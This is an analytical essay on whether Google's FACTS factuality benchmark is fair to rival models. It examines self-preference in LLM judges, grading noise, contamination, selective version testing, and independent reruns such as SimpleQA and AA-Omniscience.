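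A judge has to make many more decisions when grading a long answer. In one of the prompts Jacovi and colleagues wrote for the Grounding judges, the judge must label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support, and find the passage in the document that justifies the label. It must also decide whether a paraphrase goes too far, or whether an inference is trivial enough to allow. One unsupported claim fails the whole response, so a single lenient reading can change the grade.

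### Do models prefer their own answers?

Researchers had reported by 2023 that models tend to favour their own output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare the summaries without being told their source. The models tended to choose their own. When two models each prefer their own summaries to the other's, at least one must be overrating its own. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Models trained to recognise their own writing better also tended to favour it more.

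Wataoka and colleagues also found self-preference in GPT-4 that year, but explained it differently. According to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), they found that judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge can easily predict, which usually includes its own writing. If this explanation is right, a judge could favour its own work without recognising it, and might also favour other models that write similarly.

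A strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions with known correct answers. They looked at cases where either the judge's own answer or another model's was right, but not both. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

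The second figure may reflect confusion rather than favouritism, because a judge that got a problem wrong may not be able to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checking whether the judge still voted for it. On average, the judge chose the other model's wrong answer almost as often as its own. Confusion accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

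In a rerun of the 2024 summary experiment, GPT-4 was about 20 points *less* likely to back its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. Some bias remained after the control. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B was 19 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's. Most of the models in this study are several years old, though, so it is weaker evidence about current judges.

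Two other 2026 studies found self-preference in newer models. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. They compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model wouldn't look biased just because its answers were better. All eight favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.3 places for a small Qwen model to 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured itself by 0.7 places and Gemini 3.7 Flash by 1.2. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't show whether a model or its peers ranked its answers more accurately.

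FACTS judges grade one response at a time rather than ranking answers against each other. This is closer to the setup in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), where judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria. On an instruction-following test, this produced much less self-preference than asking judges to choose between two responses, but some remained. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own responses about four points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for its overall strictness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overrated itself by 1.5 points, and Llama 4 Maverick hardly at all. Criteria about accuracy produced less self-preference than criteria about communication.

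Objective criteria didn't remove this bias. On a programming test, GPT-5 had to predict whether code would pass particular checks. It was right 97% of the time overall, but it wrongly passed its own failing code 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models.

Self-preference isn't universal, either. *UDA* (2025) compared the ratings judges gave their own answers with the ratings other judges gave the same answers, and the differences ranged from −38% to +90%. Writing style seems to explain part of this. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style from what the judges saw by having models choose story constraints from a shared list instead of writing anything. Self-preference then disappeared, although judges still gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own. A Grounding response can run to several paragraphs,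 which gives a judge more style to favour than a short factual answer does.

### Parametric and Search

Google uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge on Parametric, grading each response three times and averaging the results. Cheng and colleagues compared this with a panel in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 each graded once, and report that the rankings stayed the same. This is useful evidence, though Gemini still supplied a third of the panel's grades and the panel included no Anthropic model. The paper doesn't give the panel's scores, so the gaps between models may have changed even if their order didn't.

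Judge bias is very unlikely to explain Gemini 3 Pro's 20.6-point lead over GPT-5 on Parametric. The judge would have had to make about 430 more grading mistakes in Gemini's favour than in GPT-5's across 2,104 questions. A judge that misread references that often would probably have ranked the models differently from the panel.

The SimpleQA Verified results are also reassuring, because Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 even with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader. If GPT-4.1 favoured OpenAI's models, Gemini's real lead was larger than the published one. Google's strength on recall tests therefore doesn't depend on a Google judge.

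The evidence is thinner for Search, where Cheng and colleagues report no comparison between Gemini 2.0 Flash and human graders or other judges. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 on Search by 6.1 points, or about 115 of the 1,884 questions. The judge marked about 250 of GPT-5's answers incorrect, and nearly half of those would have to be correct for wrongly failed answers alone to erase the gap. That seems implausible with reference answers like "October" and "Two". Regrading the public questions with a different judge would be cheap and would settle most of the remaining doubt.

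### Do mixed panels solve the problem?

Google used several judges on Grounding to reduce self-preference. Jacovi and colleagues report that in the 2024 version, models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Their published scores allow a rough check. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both judges and contestants, which gives nine scores, three of them self-grades. Each model appears once as judge and once as contestant in the self-grades, and twice in each role in the other six scores, so comparing the two averages cancels out differences in the judges' strictness and the contestants' quality. The self-grades average two to three points higher, depending on whether responses that ignored the user's request count as failures.

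A bonus that small couldn't have put Gemini first, as the scores from each judge show. These are averages of the public and private results:

| Judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.9 | 84.7 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o | 77.3 | 69.8 | 72.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6 | 83.9 | 77.7 |

GPT-4o is the neutral judge between Google and Anthropic, and it scored Gemini 7.5 points above Claude. Claude is the neutral judge between Google and OpenAI, and it scored Gemini 7.9 points above GPT-4o. Google's own judge gave Gemini the smallest lead over GPT-4o and a lead of only 3.2 points over Claude. But that judge was lenient with every model, which narrowed the gaps between scores, so the small leads don't show that it was free of favouritism.

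Stopping judges from grading models made by their own company works only if the remaining scores are adjusted for each judge's strictness. On these figures, without that adjustment, GPT-4o's score would rise to 81.8 because the strictest judge would no longer grade it, and Gemini's would fall to 81.4 because the most lenient judge would no longer grade Gemini. GPT-4o would come first even though all three judges scored it below Gemini.

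Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and never lowered accuracy. Including good judges mattered more than including many families. Google appears to have also put judge quality ahead of variety when it updated Grounding. It replaced all three judges with two that matched human ratings better, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Any favouritism by these judges now partly cancels out between Google and OpenAI, but Anthropic and xAI have no judge to offset it. If each judge gave its own company's models a four-point bonus, as GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench, Google's and OpenAI's scores would both rise by two points relative to Anthropic's. Claude 4.5 Opus trails GPT-5 by 7.5 points on Grounding, so a two-point shift wouldn't have changed their order.

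### How often the Grounding judges are wrong

Self-preference gets most of the attention, but the Grounding judges also make many mistakes that have nothing to do with who wrote the response. Google tested them on 320 responses that people had already rated. Cheng and colleagues report each judge's recall, the share of grounded responses it accepted, and its precision, the share of accepted responses that were grounded. From these we can work out that people had rated 252 of the responses grounded and 68 ungrounded, and how the judges treated each group:

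| Judge | Grounded responses accepted | Ungrounded responses accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 (83%) | 35 of 68 (51%) | 32 points |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 (73%) | 22 of 68 (32%) | 40 points |
| Average | 78% | 42% | 36 points |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about half of the responses it should have rejected. Overall, the two judges agreed with people on 76% and 72% of responses. A judge that accepted everything would have scored 79%, because most of the responses were grounded. Google chose its judges by a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded responses equal weight, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

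These mistakes shrink the differences between models. If g is the true share of a model's responses that are grounded, and the judges make the same mistakes with every model, then:

measured score = 0.78g + 0.42(1 − g) = 0.42 + 0.36g

A model that is grounded 80% of the time would score 70.8%, and one that is grounded 70% of the time would score 67.2%, so a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 3.6. Most Grounding scores have a confidence interval of about two points either way, which makes the difference between two models uncertain by about three points. A true 10-point difference would therefore barely exceed the uncertainty. The 3.6 is estimated from only 68 ungrounded responses, and the real figure could be anywhere from about two to five.

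The assumption that error rates are the same for every model can't be quite right. Under the formula, Grok 4 Fast's score of 43.1 would mean that only 3% of its responses were grounded. The formula also can't produce o4-mini's 29.3, because even a model that was never grounded should score 42. Disqualifying responses that ignore the user's request lowers scores too, but only by 1% to 5% in the 2024 version. More likely, the judges catch weaker models' mistakes more often, perhaps because those mistakes are more obvious. The 3.6-point estimate is therefore more useful for comparing strong models with each other than with weak ones.

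Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to catch. In Google's original check of about 400 responses, the three 2024 judges accepted 32% to 56% of the ungrounded ones. On the newer set of 320, they accepted 71% to 85% of the ungrounded ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different responses, but it suggests that a judge validated on one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

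### Where bias or noise could change the ranking

Random grading mistakes make a ranking less precise without favouring any company's models. But they make favouritism more damaging, because they shrink real differences between models' scores without shrinking the bias. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly accepted an extra 10% of ungrounded responses from Google's models. For a Google model that is grounded 80% of the time, this would add two points to the model's score from that judge and one point to its average across the two judges. Without this bias, the model would have to be grounded nearly three percentage points more often to gain that one point.

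A one-point bias could change some rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro finished within a point of one another on Grounding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is so close to GPT-5 overall that a one-point bias on any of the four parts could swap them. A bias of that size would barely affect Gemini 3 Pro's seven-point overall lead over GPT-5. Grounding counts for a quarter of the FACTS Score, so a bias there would have to be 28 points to account for that lead.

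Noise is the larger problem on Multimodal too, where the top three models are less than three points apart. In Google's comparison with human ratings, the judge passed 64% of responses that covered the essential facts and failed 83% of those that didn't. It did better on contradictions, passing 82% of responses without any and failing 78% of those with them. By the same calculation as for Grounding, a true 10-point difference would shrink to about five points on coverage and six on contradictions. Google doesn't name the judge, so readers can't tell which company's models it might favour.

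Noise also changes how much each part counts. If the judges shrink differences on Grounding and Multimodal more than on the short-answer parts, Parametric and Search, then the short-answer parts have more influence on the FACTS Score despite the equal weights. That would help Gemini 3 Pro, which won both of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it by 5.2 points on Grounding, and the true difference could be about 14 points if the error rates above hold for both models. Correcting for that would cut Gemini 3 Pro's overall lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro from 6.7 points to about 4.4.

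## Whether control of the test leads to overfitting

Even with fair questions and unbiased judges, a benchmark's author may be able to prepare its own model for the test. Google released Gemini 3 Pro three weeks before the FACTS suite came out. Half of the Grounding prompts were already public, but rivals had no way to prepare for the other three parts. Google could have prepared for them if the questions were ready before it finished training the model. There is no evidence that Google used this head start, so the important questions are how much it could have raised the model's score and whether outsiders would notice.

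### Four ways to inflate a score

| How the score gets inflated | What a developer needs |
|---|---|
| Test questions get into the training data (contamination) | For published questions, nothing special. For private ones, a copy |
| The developer trains on similar questions that it made for the purpose | A few published examples, though the author also knows the exact recipe |
| The developer releases whichever version scores best on the test | For published questions, nothing special. For private ones, many test runs |
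| The developer tests many versions and reports only the best result, whichever version it sells | Control over which results come out |

Every developer can do all of this with published questions. SimpleQA Verified has no private questions, since it draws them all from OpenAI's published set. Only the private half of FACTS could give Google an advantage over its rivals.

Overfitting doesn't require bad faith. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that contamination is likely even when developers try to avoid it. It adds that when many developers work to improve on the same benchmark, they will keep the methods that suit it.

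Contamination also doesn't have to produce suspiciously high scores. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks with four options each. The right option depended on an arbitrary fact that a model couldn't work out from the task. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other half, then compared the two copies on every task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from the 25% expected from guessing, and most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. The exact figures depend on the training settings. But learning an arbitrary association is close to what a recall test measures, so rewording SimpleQA's questions probably wouldn't undo the effect of any contamination.

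*Gaperon* (2025) describes a French and English model whose developers deliberately trained it on test questions late in training. Its scores rose less than they expected and stayed well short of 100%. They attribute this to the rest of the training data limiting how much the model memorised. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 76.4% on FACTS Parametric therefore doesn't prove that its training data contained no test questions.

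### How much choosing among versions can add

A model's score depends partly on luck, because another set of equally hard questions would have suited it slightly better or worse. For a model that gets 55% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this luck, is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) = 0.0157, or about 1.6 points.

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score. If the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.4 points, above the true figure. With 50 versions the excess would be about 3.5 points.

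In practice the errors aren't independent, because all the versions answer the same questions and mostly get the same ones right. If the set happens to include many questions on a topic they all know well, every score rises together, which gives the developer no reason to prefer one version. The scores differ only because of questions that some versions get right and others get wrong.

With independent errors, one version would be right and the other wrong on 49.5% of the questions (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). If two versions differ on only 10% of them, the expected excess for the best of ten shrinks to

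2.4 × √(0.10 / 0.495) = 1.1 points.

An excess of one or two points would matter on SimpleQA Verified, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 4.4 points higher than GPT-5's. It would hardly matter on Parametric, where Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 20.6 points. That part has 2,104 questions, so choosing the best of ten versions would add at most about 1.4 points at Gemini 3 Pro's level of accuracy.

These calculations assume that the versions are equally good. If they aren't, the top scorer is probably better as well as lucky, and its users get a real benefit. Testing on new questions would remove the luck and leave the real difference.

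### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is the best-documented case of developers privately testing many versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 unreleased Meta models on the Arena in the month before Meta launched Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the separate image leaderboard. Google had ten over three months. Developers could publish only the best score and keep the rest private. Most of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena.

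*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a simulation to estimate the gain from testing several versions, but it gives two different results. The gain is about 100 rating points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. (A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.) LMArena, the company that runs the Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

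The researchers also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit such noise if it is allowed to publish only the higher of two scores.

Those two scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions with that standard error, the best score would initially be about 21 points too high. LMArena's 11-point estimate implies a standard error of about 5, which would require more votes per version. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how many votes each version gets before the developer chooses one.

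LMArena's better argument is that it keeps collecting new votes, so a version's early luck won't last. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. FACTS uses fixed questions, so any luck in the chosen version's score remains.

The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were fair. The researchers call private testing an unstated policy for preferred companies and found no academic lab that used it. LMArena replies that it published the policy in March 2024, that private testing was open to any developer, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

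Training on data from the Arena made a much bigger difference. The researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on data that was 0%, 30% and 70% Arena conversations. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the Arena, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain didn't carry over.

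LMArena objects that ArenaHard differs from the Arena because it uses fixed prompts and a model as judge. FACTS also uses both, so the result may be more relevant to FACTS than to the Arena. The closest match is FACTS Grounding, where a model could learn what kind of response the judges accept. Practice on similar questions should help less with recall, because learning who played harmonica on one theme song doesn't help a model identify who played on another.

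### Who holds the private FACTS questions

The private half of FACTS has 3,716 questions: 1,052 in Parametric, 994 in Search, 811 in Multimodal and 859 in Grounding. Kaggle holds them, and because Google owns Kaggle, the questions are better protected from other developers than from Google.

Cheng and colleagues thank the Gemini team for its help but don't say who at Google can see the private questions, whether people who train Gemini are barred from seeing them, or how many unreleased versions of the model Google can test on them. Google may have a strict internal barrier, but readers have no description of one.

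Google's models have also processed the private questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the Parametric answers, and as the judge it receives each question with its reference answer. That doesn't mean Google trained on them. Rival developers also receive private questions, but not the answers, whenever Kaggle tests their models over the internet. Unless the tests are sealed inside secure hardware, everyone has to trust developers not to train on the data that passes through their servers.

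Separate scores for the public and private halves would provide a useful check, but Cheng and colleagues report only the average of the two. An outsider could work out the missing figure by running the public half, because

private score = 2 × published score − public score.

For example, if Gemini 3 Pro got 80% on the public Parametric questions, its private score would be 2 × 76.4 − 80 = 72.8%. The outsider would need to use the same model version, settings and judge. A gap of less than about 3.6 points could be chance.

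If a model scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer might have trained it on the public ones. Google's researchers had both halves, so similar scores on the two wouldn't rule out a problem at Google.

### What OpenAI's access to FrontierMath shows

OpenAI has had similar access to FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark it paid for. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI can test any company's models on them, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only ahead of the o3 launch.

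As a safeguard, Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still see the problems. A developer with the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them, or train on similar ones.

Epoch AI later went further with Tier 4, the hardest set, and withheld 20 of its 48 problems completely. This allows a comparison between problems whose solutions OpenAI had and problems whose solutions it didn't. The figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

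| Model and problem set | Solved, OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, OpenAI didn't have them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, whereas training on the other problems should produce the opposite result. Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro results and found that neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant.

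This is reassuring, but the comparison is weak. The withheld Tier 4 problems may be easier, and testing another company's model on both groups would help to show whether they are. On Tiers 1–3, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so OpenAI's access could have raised its model's score by as much as 25 points or not at all. Both models were also tested before Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

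Even a large gap between the score a developer reports and the score an outsider measures doesn't have to mean overfitting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's FrontierMath results may differ from Epoch AI's because OpenAI used better tools, more computing power or a different set of problems.

Developers also benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests themselves, as Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu points out in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A company that trains on its own benchmark can no longer use it to find out whether its next model is better. Google's researchers therefore have a good reason of their own to protect the private FACTS questions, though people selling the model may care more about the launch score.

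### What fresh questions have revealed

The most direct test for overfitting is to write new questions of the same kind and see which models' scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators at Scale AI saw three of the original problems at a time and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without using any language model. The final set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

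A fresh set is useful only if it is no harder than the original, so the researchers ran several checks. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two older models that couldn't have trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, including most of the Mistral and Phi families. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to drop further. But the leading models, including Gemini, GPT and Claude, showed little or no drop.

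Zhang and colleagues thought the best models might have been trained on the old problems too, but reasoned well enough to solve the new ones anyway. On a recall test, reasoning ability doesn't help a model produce an obscure date it never learned, so a fresh set of factual questions should expose contamination more clearly than GSM1k did.

Newer studies have found larger effects. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran a comparison between 89 familiar coding tasks and versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder. The comparison can't rule this out, because every model tested could have been trained on the originals.

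The same study found direct evidence of contamination in base models, which have had only the first stage of training. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. It reproduced 96% of one programming test and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE fell from first to last of four models. This correction is harsh, because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway.

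For TriviaQA, one of the recall tests that SimpleQA replaced, none of the four models reproduced more than 0.3% of the questions. The method counts only complete matches, so it could miss a model that had learned many of the answers.

Epoch AI suspects contamination on SimpleQA Verified too, in Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. It lists Qwen3-Max at 49%, compared with 40% for an open-weight Alibaba model released two months earlier. That gap is weak evidence of contamination, since a newer model may simply have better factual recall.

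Alibaba's earlier Qwen2.5 models give some reason for the suspicion. The Decoder reports that they relied heavily on memorised data in mathematics and struggled with newly generated problems as the number of steps grew. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the study behind that report, gave models only the first part of a problem, such as the first 60%, and checked whether they could complete the text or still answer correctly. A similar check would work on SimpleQA Verified, though its short questions leave less text to complete.

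The need for such checks has grown. The best model in Google's original results got about 55% of SimpleQA Verified right, and Epoch AI now lists a best score of 94%. Because the questions and answers are public, the rise could come from better knowledge, contamination or both.

### Training for factuality or for the test

A developer that writes a factuality test because it cares about factuality will probably also train its models to be factual. Google could lead FACTS for that reason alone. For example, every answer in the Parametric test appears in Wikipedia, so a model that learned more from Wikipedia would score higher and also give its users more correct answers. The gain would be overfitting only if it disappeared when the questions changed.

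Different kinds of new questions can separate the explanations:

| Where Gemini's lead comes from | Private FACTS questions | Fresh questions made the same way | Outsiders' questions of a different kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge | Lead holds | Lead holds | Lead holds |
| Training on the public questions | Lead shrinks | Lead shrinks | Lead shrinks |
| Training on both halves | Lead holds | Lead shrinks | Lead shrinks |
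| Training on look-alike questions | Lead holds | Lead holds | Lead shrinks |

The most useful test would be a new version of Parametric, because it could reveal training on the private questions. Outsiders can't reproduce Google's method exactly, since Google hasn't named the five models it used to filter the questions. But they could correct for a difference in difficulty by also testing models released well before FACTS, such as OpenAI's o3. If o3 lost three points on the new questions and Gemini 3 Pro lost ten, the extra seven would suggest overfitting. With 2,000 new questions, the margin of error on that difference would be about four points.

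Until someone does this, OpenAI's SimpleQA is a partial substitute, because Google had no special access to it. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 22 points on SimpleQA, slightly more than on Parametric. If early access to FACTS had helped Gemini 3 Pro a lot, its lead should have been larger on Google's test than on OpenAI's. Google could have trained on SimpleQA's public questions, but OpenAI could have done so too.

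The Grounding results are also evidence against heavy overfitting. Google has had those prompts the longest, yet Gemini 3 Pro did worse on them than its predecessor. Overfitting could still explain a few points of Gemini 3 Pro's lead on Parametric, but probably not most of it.

Search is harder to judge because Gemini 3 Pro's lead there is smaller and many of the questions draw on Google's Knowledge Graph. If training on that database produced the lead, the lead would also appear on the private questions and on any new ones made the same way. Outsiders would have to build their question chains from a different source to test whether it did.

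## Whether the ranking holds when outsiders do the measuring

Outsiders can check a developer's leaderboard by rerunning its test or by building their own test of the same ability. A rerun can reveal that the author misreported a score or ran a rival's model on poor settings. But it uses the author's questions and answer key, so any bias in those will carry over to the new results. A separate test can expose that bias. However, if the two tests produce different rankings, the reason may be hard to identify, because the tests usually differ in topics, difficulty and instructions as well as authorship.

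### Running the author's test again

Epoch AI publishes the code for its own runs of SimpleQA Verified and a log of the models' answers and grades, so a reader who doubts a score can look up individual questions. But its current scores aren't directly comparable with Google's, because Epoch now tells models to guess.

For OpenAI's original SimpleQA questions, researchers at two rival companies have tested the same model, GPT-5. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, whose team includes OpenAI researchers, GPT-5 answered 49% of the bare questions correctly and 44% incorrectly, and declined the other 7%. That gives

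F1 = 2 × 49 / (2 × 49 + 2 × 44 + 7) = 98 / 193 = 50.8%.

Haas and colleagues at Google had reported 50.5 for OpenAI's model, almost the same score that OpenAI's own researchers gave it. This is reassuring, because a benchmark's author can make its own model look better by testing competing models carelessly.

Epoch AI has also checked what developers report about their own models. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's score with its own, in percent:

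| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

(Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.)

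None of the differences is statistically significant, and the eight models rank in the same order in both columns. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Its test could have missed a modest exaggeration by any one developer, since a difference had to reach about four to six points to count as significant. Six of the eight developers' scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference was only 0.7 points.

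This result carries over to factuality only in part. It is some evidence against outright misreporting, at least on a public test that anyone can rerun. But multiple-choice questions can be graded without a judge model, and there is little reason for a model to leave one unanswered. The developers were also reporting only their own models' scores, whereas a leaderboard's author reports its rivals' scores too. Matching scores from two runs of the same questions also can't show whether the questions favour anyone.

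Developers' figures for false statements can also be less stable than their science scores. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that after launching GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI changed the hallucination rate it had published for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4% and then back again. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, and later said the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Outsiders who test the commercial product would catch such a discrepancy, provided they have the test questions.

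### A separate test of recall

Artificial Analysis released its own recall test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The firm wanted to test facts that people need at work rather than trivia (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. It tried them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard, and it rewrote or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of the source rather than the subject.

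Artificial Analysis instructs each model to give only the answer and tells it that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades the response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm chose this grader because its grades matched human grades more often than those from GPT-5 and two open-weight models did.

A test from an independent firm can therefore still depend on the companies it ranks. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the questions might suit GPT-5 and related models. That would help OpenAI, so it can't explain a win for Google. A lenient Gemini judge could help Google, but probably not by much, because the answers are so short.

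The headline score, the Omniscience Index, is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers. The firm also reports a hallucination rate. If p, i and a are the numbers of partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered incorrectly out of those it failed to get right, not the share of all its answers that were false. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered 81% of the remaining 61% incorrectly, or about 49% of all questions. Its index was therefore about −10.

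Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer questions right (36%) but only about 31% wrong, and it came first at launch with an index of 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth out of 36.

### How the results compare with FACTS

Gemini 3 Pro came out two days after AA-Omniscience and immediately ranked first. Its index of 13 was well ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus's, and its accuracy was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous leader in accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The table compares the accuracy of five models on AA-Omniscience and FACTS Parametric. Gemini 3 Pro's figure comes from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro's place comes from the launch ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), where it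 was third on accuracy, behind Grok 4 and GPT-5.

| Model | FACTS Parametric (%) | Rank | AA-Omniscience (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1 | 54 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 2 | 36 to 39 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 58.5 | 3 | 39 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 4 | 39 | 3 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 | 5 | 36 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The differences in rank are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so

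correlation = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

With only five models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time, so the correlation is weak evidence that the tests agree in general. The evidence on first place is much stronger, because Gemini 3 Pro beat every rival by about 15 points or more on a test that Google didn't write.

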